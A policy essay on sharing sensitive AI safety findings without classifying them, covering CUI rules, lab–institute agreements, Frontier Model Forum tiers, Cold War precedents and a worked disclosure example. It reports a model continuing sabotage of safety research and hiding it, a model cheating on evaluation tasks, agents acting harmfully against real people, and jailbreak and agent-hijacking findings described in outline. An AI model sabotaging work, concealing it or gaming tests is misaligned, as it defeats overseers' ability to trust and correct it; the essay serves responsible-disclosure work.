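# Sharing sensitive AI safety findings without classifying them

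## The channels between publishing a finding and classifying it

AI safety research produces some findings that both defenders and attackers can use. For example, a company needs to know exactly how a user got past its model's protections before it can repair them, but the same description would show other people how to get past them. Researchers can publish such a finding, as scientists normally do, or a government can classify it, which means making it secret by law and limiting it to people with a security clearance. Several channels fall between these two options. Each is a standing arrangement that sets who may receive a finding, what they may do with it and what protects it.

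Three channels matter most in the United States and Britain. US agencies have rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits them to safeguard. Companies sign nondisclosure agreements with government institutes, which test models early and promise not to pass on what they learn except as the contract allows. Rival AI companies have agreed to warn each other about threats and flaws. Each channel is meant to preserve peer scrutiny (examination of a finding by competent people who did not produce it) while limiting the spread of capability-relevant information (details that would help someone build, unlock or misuse a dangerous AI capability).

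### One flaw and where it could go

In 2026 testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, searched for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI had not yet released. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's protections on many forbidden requests without a redesign for each one. In every round the testers found some that worked for cyberattacks, often within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's skill on public hacking benchmarks, and some kept working through long tasks in which the model looked for software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them. OpenAI described all this in one paragraph of its system card, the safety document it issues with a model. It said it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks by launch, and that UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

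If the testers had put the working prompts on the web, any academic could have tried them on other companies' models, worked out why they work and checked whether OpenAI's repair held. Anyone who wanted help breaking into a bank could have used them too. A repair limits that harm, but a published prompt can't be withdrawn, and if similar jailbreaks keep turning up, it is a good starting point for finding the next one.

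Classification would have caused different problems. If the American counterpart of UK AISI had found the flaw and an official had classified it, the prompts would have been about as safe from spread as a government can make them. But the OpenAI employees who have to repair the filter could not lawfully have read the prompts without a clearance. Other companies might have had the same flaw and never heard of it.

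The jailbreaks were in fact shared under the access agreement. OpenAI's engineers received them, the public got the paragraph, and outside researchers got nothing they could run. The other two channels would have reached different people. An American agency could have marked the prompts as CUI and sent them to engineers without clearances, if an existing law or policy covered that type of information. Under the companies' own agreement, OpenAI could have warned its competitors, who might then have fixed the same weakness before anyone attacked it, but a university lab would still have been excluded.

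### The organisations that handle the findings

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It is the industry's main federal contact for testing commercial AI. When it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, so one evaluation can involve both a company's trade secrets and government secrets.

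UK AISI changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. It tests AI models for misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, effects on society, autonomous behaviour and the strength of their safeguards. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it declined to certify models as safe because it judged the science too young. Its work overlaps with that of CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department. Anthropic had both institutes test several versions of its jailbreak defences before deployment. UK AISI still publishes detailed reports, but Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed an account that the administration had told the Commerce Department's evaluators to stop publishing theirs.

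In March 2025, member firms of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit supported by leading AI companies, signed an agreement to share information. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as people trying to break into or manipulate models, and "capabilities of concern", for example in biological weapons or offensive hacking.

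### Four kinds of finding

The Forum's list is a fair start on naming what people hold, though it needs one addition.

Capability measurements estimate what a model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its GPT-6 Astra model announced that Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could publish that conclusion without helping anyone carry out an attack, but the detailed evidence behind such a conclusion could help attackers. When the security company Irregular tested the same model, it found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and built a working exploit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the result only in general terms, because such flaws may still be present in systems people are running.

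Safeguard flaws are weaknesses that let a user get past a model's protections. Reporting one in full is nearly the same as publishing an attack, because anyone can use a working prompt directly. Aggregate results are safer to share. The UK government could announce that every system UK AISI had tested remained open to some form of bypass without publishing any of the prompts.

Threat reports describe who is trying to misuse or steal a model, how, and what traces they leave. Publishing one can warn the attackers as well as the victims.

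The Forum's list mostly leaves out evidence about a model's own behaviour, apart from a mention of autonomy. UK AISI put GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, in situations where sabotage of safety research had already begun. The model continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it to the user. OpenAI published these figures, which are of very little use to an attacker. On 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's own cyber tests took potentially harmful action against real people and organisations. UK AISI (2026) disclosed the incident along with a full technical report. Findings about a model's own behaviour are usually the easiest to publish, with exceptions such as a detailed account of how a model evades its monitors.

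### Why classification shuts out most of the people who could help

President Obama's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets the rules for classification. Only an "original classification authority", who can be the President, the Vice President, an agency head or an official with delegated power, can classify information in the first place. Agencies reported only 2,557 of these authorities for fiscal 2009, down from 4,109 a year earlier, according to the National Archives. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include scientific matters relating to national security and vulnerabilities of systems. Finally, the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The degree of damage determines whether the information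 is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

To read the result, a person must have a clearance (a favourable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know that particular information.

A jailbreak that a company's staff find in the company's own model does not meet the ownership test for classification unless the government comes to control the information. Classification also limits who can work on a finding. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), only US citizens can obtain security clearances, which excludes a significant portion of the AI experts in America, and even citizens typically wait several months for a Secret clearance. Non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields, according to an article in Lawfare, so the citizenship rule heavily affects university labs as well as companies. In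 an emergency, an agency head can disclose classified material to uncleared people, but only as much as is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland.

Classification can also last too long. If the classifying official cannot settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years of secrecy. The official could instead tie the end to an event, such as a repair, but the system is built around periods of years, and a jailbreak may be useful for only days.

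In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate body of law, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, according to Just Security. The affair reportedly began when Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to obtain information useful for cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then telephoned the Treasury Secretary and other officials (SiliconANGLE 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). If that account is right, senior officials learned of a safeguard flaw by phone call, outside any standing channel.

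### The 1985 directive and the missing middle

American science policy largely rejected channels between publication and classification long before AI. In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson concluded that a good deal of technology had leaked, but that open scientific communication was a minor route. President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

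The directive covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies must use classification, and they may not restrict unclassified work except as US statutes provide. The Defense Department recommitted itself to this policy in 2008, after complaints about new limits on unclassified research since the September 11 attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. A later memo by Under Secretary Carter, which the Federation of American Scientists also covered, called classification "the only appropriate mechanism".

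There is a good argument for such a blunt rule. A vague "sensitive" label lacks the criteria, responsible officials and appeals panel that classification has, unless somebody creates them. Academics still had reason to be wary. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found a loophole for control in the directive and the memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers.

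If a university team finds a jailbreak while working on a federal grant, the funding agency can classify the result under the directive or leave it alone. If the agency would rather have the team send the prompt to the affected companies and publish only a description, it needs either a statute that authorizes this or the team's goodwill. If OpenAI makes the same discovery internally, it is proprietary research, so the directive does not apply, and the company can withhold what it likes and share the rest by contract. It is less clear whether the directive covers CAISI's tests. Federal scientists run them on a company's property under a promise of confidentiality, and one could argue either way about whether scientists ordinarily publish that sort of result. The directive therefore provides no middle channel, and anyone who wants one has to assemble it from statutes and contracts that Congress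 and the companies' lawyers mostly wrote for other purposes.

### Five jobs that peer scrutiny does

Peer scrutiny comes in five kinds, and a finding can get some without the others. The kinds require very different amounts of the dangerous detail.

The first reason to share a sensitive finding with a second team is to catch errors. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI caught its own mistake, but its first judgement had underestimated the danger, and a second team could catch such an error if the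 first stopped looking.

Repeating the work takes the most detail, because whoever repeats it needs the artefact itself, and even that may not be enough. When UK AISI attacked GPT-5.6, it had access to the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring model, the exact wording of its policies and live feedback from its filters. An outsider who had the prompt but not this access could fail to find similar attacks, and would then learn little about whether UK AISI was right.

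Disputing how a finding is interpreted requires much less disclosure. METR, an independent evaluator, measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete by itself. It found an unusually high rate of cheating on the tests, so it declined to treat the result as a robust measurement. OpenAI attributed the behaviour partly to training that makes the model more persistent. Readers can weigh the two accounts without either side having to release anything harmful.

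OpenAI built on UK AISI's discovery of a set of universal jailbreaks by hardening its biological safeguards against them. A university group with a cleverer filter design could not test the design on those jailbreaks because the group does not have them.

Public accountability, the last of the five, is the ability of citizens and legislators to see whether companies and officials acted on what they knew. It needs the least technical detail of the five, and in the US it is doing badly. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a classified process for judging the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to the strongest models. The administration finalised the scheme's framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House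 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Secrecy may be justified for a benchmark of hacking skill, but it is harder to justify for the rules of a voluntary programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on trust in institutions.

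A channel can serve one of these jobs well and another not at all. The agreement between OpenAI and UK AISI let only two organisations repeat the work. Judging a channel fairly means asking who can still do each of the five jobs, how many people ended up holding the capability-relevant details, and how well they protect them. The answers depend heavily on how much of the finding its holder puts into the channel.

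## Deciding which parts of a finding to hold back

Most sensitive findings contain a small dangerous part and a lot of material that would be of little use to attackers. For example, OpenAI could tell the public that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and that they worked for cyberattacks, because most of the danger lay in the prompts. Anyone holding such a finding can decide separately whether to share each of five parts: the fact that the problem exists, its severity, its domain, the method behind it, and the artefacts, which are things people can use directly, such as working prompts, code or datasets.

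For each part, the holder should ask how much it would help a defender who is trying to repair the flaw, an attacker who wants to use it, and a checker who wants to know whether the finding is true. These are rough answers for a safeguard flaw:

| Part | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains | What a checker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A reason to look | A reason to look | A claim to ask about |
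| Severity | How urgently to act | Whether the flaw is worth the trouble | A figure to dispute |
| Domain | Which product or team to start with | A narrower search | Which experts to consult |
| Method | Enough to fix the whole class of flaw | Most of the work, for someone skilled | Enough to judge whether the test was sound |
| Artefacts | A way to confirm the repair | A working attack, for anyone | An exact repeat of the test |

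Researchers usually disclose the domain of a finding and hold back the method. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a guide to measuring how well models resist jailbreaks, distinguishes releases that only record a weakness from those that make it much easier to exploit. It suggests that public reports can include aggregate results, system versions, broad categories of attack, scoring methods and cleaned-up examples.

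Methods are the hardest part to decide on, because the same details help both people checking a finding and people trying to misuse it. Testers often have to give a model extra tools or training to draw out its best performance, a process they call elicitation. A reader can't judge a claim that a model is harmless without knowing how hard the testers tried to elicit harmful behavior. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, even though some research on assessing those capabilities is in everyone's interest.

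*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, splits its material in two. The public gets the test protocol, sanitized prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on what the researchers removed. The full transcripts are available to affected companies, so that they can repair their products, and to peer reviewers in confidence. The right split isn't always obvious, though. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop on modeling AI risks thought a risk model's structure was often more useful to share than its numbers, which are more sensitive and carry over less well to other settings.

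### The Corson criteria

The panel that Dale Corson led in the early 1980s wanted a high bar for any restriction short of classification. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recommended leaving university research entirely open unless the technology met all of these criteria:

1. The technology is advancing quickly, and basic science in the area soon turns into applications.
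2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of process or production.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other possible sources are friendly countries whose controls are as secure.

If "a hostile state" replaces "the Soviet Union" in the panel's criteria, a universal jailbreak for a leading model plausibly meets those on speed, military use and advantage. It will often fail the criterion on sources, because anyone with an account, in any country, can look for jailbreaks. The fit is rough because the panel was thinking about areas of technology, and a jailbreak is a single flaw that may be fixable.

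When research met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel called it a "gray area" and allowed written agreements with strict limits. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on projects it supported. It could also ask a university to send it certain manuscripts when submitting them to the publisher, and would then have 60 days to request changes. The university kept the right to publish without making those changes. The panel also wanted the government to regularly tally the restrictions it imposed.

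### The NSA's voluntary review

Cryptology, the study of making and breaking codes, was already trying something similar. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had long dominated the field. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods of their own. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt these methods or learn how weak their existing codes were.

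In 1980 the American Council on Education formed a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members felt they couldn't judge the need for secrecy. It proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody would have to follow the agency's or the committee's advice.

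George Davida, a computer scientist on the group, dissented. He doubted that anyone could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. The Patent Office had earlier put one of his inventions under a secrecy order that lasted only a few months. An advisory committee of the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the work, called the plan a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's mission, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*.

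Accounts differ on what became of the scheme. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, argued that it had failed, and quoted a 1982 book that described it as "all but officially ignored". Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted about 46 papers that had gone through the process, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. That's a respectable number, although MIT routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography results anyway. The agency thought that two of the 46 had national security implications, and the parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction.

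The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described the procedure as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting chilling effect on research. But Bobby Inman, who directed the NSA when the scheme began, told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. By his account, it lasted about a decade. Both accounts could be right if the procedure remained officially in effect after most authors had stopped using it.

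The holder of a finding has to decide what to withhold before the first copy goes out. Xerox refused to let one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, submit a paper on new encryption functions to a journal. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) blamed the NSA, writing that it had threatened to stop buying from a division of the company. By his account, Xerox had already distributed the paper for months without conditions. Gilmore had a copy, so he posted the text online and offered printed copies for $10.

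This kind of review would be harder in AI. Wallerstein thought cryptology was special because it had only a few dozen researchers, few problem papers, and a single agency that understood the work and used it. AI is a far larger field. The Corson panel also doubted that the arrangement would suit other fields, though it was willing to consider using it where the right conditions existed.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

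The AI companies made their own attempt at deciding what to hold back in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which covers tests of whether models could help someone cause biological harm. It sorts information by category, so nobody has to review each paper.

| Tier | Who receives it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific domain, methods in outline, participants' backgrounds, models tested, sample tasks, how the testers analysed the results, main findings, public benchmark methods and results, limitations |
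| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, ways of enhancing the model |
| 3 | Only those responsible for guarding against the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

Tier 3 is the most restrictive, but the holder still tells the developer and may also tell government agencies. The holder may later share a vulnerability more widely, once the developer has patched it or after a set time, such as 12 months.

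Of the 18 categories in the brief, eight can change tier depending on the results. Main findings are normally public, for example, but a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat may not be. Some experts also want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need the details to test the claim. Many experts wanted to publish ways of enhancing a model, but there was no consensus, so these methods went into Tier 2. As a compromise, a public report might include how many hours the testers spent and which general principles they used.

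The brief's guidance on naming models is inconsistent. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts could then help, but advises against naming a model whose exploitable flaw could significantly increase biological risk. Both recommendations apply to a released model with such a flaw. The Frontier Model Forum called the tiers preliminary, but its *Publications* page lists no revision among the briefs issued up to July 2026.

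### Whether others will find it and whether anyone can fix it

The tiers account for repair but not for whether someone else is about to make the same discovery. If attackers will find a flaw on their own within a month, hiding it for a year gives at most a month of protection and leaves other defenders uninformed for the remaining eleven months.

The holder has to estimate how soon others would find the same thing, using clues such as how long the discovery took, whether it is a variation on a published technique and whether another team has reported something close. UK AISI often needed only hours to find jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which suggests that they would not stay secret for long. But its testers could see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring model, which an ordinary attacker can't, so the same search might take an outsider much longer.

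*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' protections weaken over several turns of conversation, names the general strategies that worked, such as presenting a request as academic, because earlier papers had already described them. It withholds the exact prompts, though researchers can ask for them. The author did not notify the companies, reasoning that the study had found no new technical vulnerability. That is a reasonable argument for publishing the strategies, but a company might still want to know that a known strategy works on its current model.

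How long a flaw should stay secret depends on whether it can be fixed. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so keeping them secret until then did very little harm. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't patch copies on other people's machines, so there is no natural date to end the secrecy. People who run the model still need enough warning to add their own protections.

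Fixing a flaw also requires a way to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose a university lab finds a way to make a popular chatbot help people break into computer networks. The user has to work patiently through a conversation, and the technique succeeds about four times in ten. The lab has a written description of the technique and 30 working prompts, and nobody else seems to know about it. The case and its numbers are fictional.

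The lab considers three audiences: the company's safety team, a trusted circle of 40 people at other AI companies and government institutes, and the public. It shares a part with a group when

benefit to that group > chance of a leak × harm if the part leaks.

The lab measures both harm and benefit in ordinary cyberattacks so that it can compare them. A harm of 60 means about 60 extra attacks if the part reaches attackers before the company repairs the chatbot. A benefit of 10 means sharing the part is worth as much as preventing 10 attacks. Anyone who has the prompts can work out the method, so each score counts only what a part adds to the parts above it. The lab puts the chance of a leak to attackers at 1% if it shares a part with the company, 10% if it shares it with the circle, and 100% if it publishes it, since attackers can read it too.

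| Part | Harm if leaked | Company: benefit against expected harm | Trusted circle: benefit against expected harm | Public: benefit against expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 1 | 5 against 0.01, share | 3 against 0.1, share | 4 against 1, share |
| Severity | 2 | 10 against 0.02, share | 5 against 0.2, share | 5 against 2, share |
| Domain | 4 | 10 against 0.04, share | 5 against 0.4, share | 3 against 4, hold |
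| Method | 60 | 40 against 0.6, share | 25 against 6, share | 10 against 60, hold |
| Prompts | 200 | 50 against 2, share | 12 against 20, hold | 8 against 200, hold |

The company gets everything. The circle gets the method, because other companies can use it to look for the same weakness in their own models. It doesn't get the prompts, which suit only one chatbot and would help them less. The public learns that a widely used chatbot has a flaw and how often the technique works.

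Some of these decisions are close. Releasing the domain to the public narrowly fails, and because the numbers are guesses, that decision could easily go the other way. The circle would get the prompts if the chance of a leak were below 6% (12 divided by 200). A smaller circle might meet that threshold, since every extra recipient adds to the risk.

Suppose the company repairs the chatbot, which cuts each harm to a tenth. Some harm remains because variants of the technique may still work. If the benefits stay the same, the public can see the domain (benefit 3, harm 0.4) and the method (10 against 6), but not the prompts (8 against 20). The circle can now see the prompts (12 against 2). If the model had open weights, the harms would not drop this way, and on these scores the method would stay out of public view indefinitely.

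Publishing also does less harm if attackers might find the method on their own. If there is a chance *r* that they will find it before the repair anyway, publishing adds only 60 × (1 − *r*) attacks. That falls below the benefit of 10 when *r* is above five in six, or about 83%, so the lab would have to be fairly sure that attackers were close to finding the method.

The Forum's tiers would be stricter in this case, keeping the method from most of the circle until the company had patched the chatbot, because they allow information to spread only when there is high confidence that wider circulation is safe. The lab's rule allows some risk if the benefit is large enough. It takes more account of the harm secrecy can do, but its results depend heavily on who estimates the risks and benefits.

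### Exaggerated danger and hidden embarrassment

The lab filled in the table itself and may have misjudged the harm. If it overestimated the harm from the method more than sixfold, it should have published the method straight away. The NSA overestimated the harm from publishing encryption research. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the new encryption ideas caught on much more slowly than he had expected, and that the damage to national security was less dramatic than he had feared. The National Academies found that open science was only a minor route for leaks, which also suggests that the harm from publishing can be overestimated.

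Those were officials' fears, but researchers often have a reason to err the other way. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, pointed out to Corrigan-Gibbs that someone who has made a breakthrough wants people to know about it. Martin Hellman, one of the Stanford cryptographers who defied the NSA, admitted that in the heat of the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right.

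The more serious worry is that people may hide embarrassing results by calling them too dangerous to publish, especially when a company finds a flaw in its own product. Even well-meant withholding can protect a company's reputation. *Unvalidated Trust* keeps the key that matches models to companies in its restricted set, which stops attackers from picking out the weakest model but also spares its maker some bad publicity. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought that companies may have strong reasons to suppress information unless the law protects them when they disclose it. They suggested safe harbours, rules that protect those who report a problem from being held liable.

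Splitting a finding into parts makes it harder for a company to use security as an excuse for hiding embarrassing facts. Those facts are usually that a flaw exists and how bad it is, which help attackers least. A company has a good reason to withhold the prompts that expose a flaw, but it should have to explain itself if it still won't give the failure rate after a repair. Outsiders can also check the scoring, as the study group's appeals committee was meant to do for cryptology papers. Setting a fixed date to reconsider each withheld part would stop secrecy from continuing by default.

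Independent scorers should assess the benefits of publishing as carefully as the harms. In 1977 Hellman argued that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. Inman had been puzzled that academics cared about the subject, but he later changed his mind. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now want to know how quickly the researchers could make strong encryption available. The NSA had overestimated the harm from publishing and failed to see who needed the work. A lab that asks only security experts to score its findings could easily make the same mistakes.

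## Using the rules for controlled unclassified information

US agencies can limit who sees an unclassified finding only through the system for controlled unclassified information (CUI), because its rules bar them from inventing their own controls.

Federal agencies used to have their own labels for sensitive information that wasn't classified. The Pentagon used "For Official Use Only", while the State Department used "Sensitive but Unclassified". According to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*, a 2009 report found more than 100 such categories, many of them with no clear public definition. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13556* (2010) replaced them with a single programme run by the National Archives. The working rules are in Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online as the eCFR's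 *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016).

### Is the finding CUI at all?

Information is CUI only if the government, or someone acting on its behalf, created it or holds it. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or permit agencies to protect that type of information.

If OpenAI's staff discover a jailbreak in an OpenAI model and keep it on the company's own computers, no official can make it CUI, however dangerous it is. If OpenAI sends a copy to CAISI, that copy can be CUI, but the one on OpenAI's computers stays outside the rules. If CAISI's testers instead find the jailbreak and send it to OpenAI with a CUI marking, OpenAI has CUI on its systems. The regulation treats restating or paraphrasing as "re-use" of the original, so an engineer who summarises CAISI's report in a bug ticket has probably made another CUI document.

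The CUI rules may or may not cover a university team on a federal grant, depending on whether the grant puts the team's records under the agency's control. The team could also cite the 1985 directive on fundamental research, which calls for a statute to restrict unclassified research, whereas CUI controls can rest on a regulation or a policy alone.

The legal permission has to be specific. A statute that exempts a type of information from disclosure is enough, but an agency head's general power to assess risks is not. So CAISI's director can't designate a jailbreak as CUI just by deciding that it's dangerous. The jailbreak has to fit one of the approved categories in the public CUI Registry.

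### Finding a category for an AI result

The National Archives' *CUI Registry* has no category for AI, so an official with an AI finding has to use one designed for something else. The newest entry in the registry's change log dates from September 2022, a couple of months before ChatGPT came out, and concerns energy infrastructure.

The CUI category "information system vulnerability information" is the natural choice for a working jailbreak. The University of Texas at El Paso lists it under critical infrastructure in the examples of CUI it gives its researchers. The category clearly suits flaws like those CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. It fits less well for a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin, because the computer system is working normally and the danger is in what the chatbot writes.

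The proprietary business information category better fits what a developer tells CAISI in confidence, such as how its filters work. The export-controlled category could cover weapons-related technical data that a model produced during a test, but only if the data fall under one of the two main sets of export regulations.

Some findings don't clearly fit any CUI category. If CAISI measures a model's hacking ability in its own tests, the score isn't a vulnerability in anyone's system, and it is hard to call it the developer's trade secret once the model is on sale. The same is true of the rate at which a model sabotages its users' work. CAISI could decline to publish either figure, or ask an official to classify it, but would struggle to justify a CUI marking.

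### Who may read it, and how they must keep it

Every category is either CUI Basic or CUI Specified. If the underlying law allows protection without describing how, the information is Basic and a standard set of controls applies. Vulnerability information is in this group. If the law sets its own handling rules, the information is Specified, and holders follow those rules and use the Basic controls for anything those rules don't cover. Specified rules may be stricter than the Basic ones or just different, so Specified isn't a higher grade of secrecy.

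Reading CUI requires a "lawful Government purpose" but not a security clearance. Such a purpose is any activity that the US government authorises or recognises as within its own legal powers or those of outside bodies such as state police forces. An OpenAI engineer repairing a filter with CAISI's help would plausibly qualify, whether or not they were a US citizen, but an academic who was merely curious would not.

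The agency should sign a written agreement with an outside recipient where feasible. If it isn't feasible and the agency's mission requires sharing, the agency can still send the information and tell the recipient that the government strongly encourages them to protect it. This is useful in an emergency, but the protection is weak because the CUI rules bind people outside the executive branch only through agreements.

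An agency can narrow the audience further with a limited dissemination control, a short code in the marking. The choice of code matters a lot for AI findings:

| Code | Who may receive the information | Effect on an AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| FED ONLY | Executive branch employees and the armed forces | The developer can't see the flaw it has to repair |
| FEDCON | The same people, plus contractors who need it for their contract | A developer with only a voluntary testing agreement may not count as a contractor |
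| NOFORN | No foreign governments and no non-US citizens | Shuts out UK AISI and many of the developer's own engineers |
| REL TO | Only the foreign countries or organisations that the marking lists | Could let UK AISI in |
| DL ONLY | Only the people or organisations on an attached list | Suits working prompts |

Only the agency that designated the information can add codes such as NOFORN, and an official who still has significant doubts after consulting the agency's policy should leave them off. Contractors often assume that all CUI must stay with US persons even without such a code, but *CUI and Export Controls*, a guide from the security company TrustedSec, describes this as a misconception. CUI used as the rules intend avoids the citizenship requirement that makes classification awkward for AI, but adding NOFORN carelessly brings that requirement back.

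The physical rules are mild. Holders must keep CUI under their direct control or behind at least one physical barrier, and they can send it by ordinary post as long as nothing on the envelope reveals what is inside. The rules for computers are more extensive. When an agency sets security requirements for CUI Basic on outsiders' systems, it must use NIST Special Publication 800-171. The version that applies to Pentagon contractors has 110 controls, covering matters such as who can log in and how the organisation records and responds to incidents. A large AI company probably does much of this already, but a three-person university lab might spend more time meeting the standard than it spent studying the jailbreak it wants to share.

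Control should end as soon as the information no longer needs it. Where feasible, the agency states a date or an event in advance, and any holder must be able to verify the event without special access. "When the developer publicly announces a repair" would work, but "when the developer has patched its servers" would not. Ending control this way suits jailbreaks much better than the ten-year default for classified information. The end of control doesn't authorise anyone to publish the information, though. A leak doesn't end control either, so if somebody posts a CUI prompt on the web, the people who received it properly must go on protecting it.

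### Marking a report page by page

In a fictional case, CAISI tests a model from a developer called Merrow and writes a six-page report. The model is already on sale, and Merrow has not yet fixed the flaw the testers found. CAISI puts the banner "CUI//ISVI/PROPIN" on every page to show that the report contains vulnerability and proprietary information. It also marks each section separately. The regulation encourages section markings but does not require them, and anyone who uses them must also mark the uncontrolled sections, which the Pentagon usually does with "(U)".

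| Page | What is on it | Section marking | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Title, the name of the agency that applied the marking, a contact, the terms for decontrol | (U) | A title can be neutral |
| 2 | Why and how CAISI ran the tests; the filters failed in 12 of 30 attempts | (U) | The failure rate alone does not reveal how to attack |
| 3 | How Merrow's filters work, from documents that Merrow supplied in confidence | (CUI//PROPIN) | Proprietary information |
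| 4 | The technique that beats the filters | (CUI//ISVI) | Vulnerability information |
| 5 | With the filters off, the model broke into five of eight simulated networks | (U) | No category clearly applies |
| 6 | The testers scored their first batch wrongly and had to repeat it | (U) | Agencies may not use CUI to hide mistakes |

The working prompts go in a separate annex with the banner "CUI//ISVI//DL ONLY" and a list of the nine people at CAISI and Merrow who may receive it. If CAISI had put the prompts in the main report, the banner for the whole document would have had to match its most sensitive page, and the other pages would have become harder to share. Splitting the document also helps if CAISI wants to warn a rival developer, because it can send page 4 without page 3, which contains Merrow's trade secrets.

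The decontrol terms need similar care. Control of page 4 ends when Merrow publicly announces a repair, but page 3 stays controlled because the repair doesn't make Merrow's design any less confidential.

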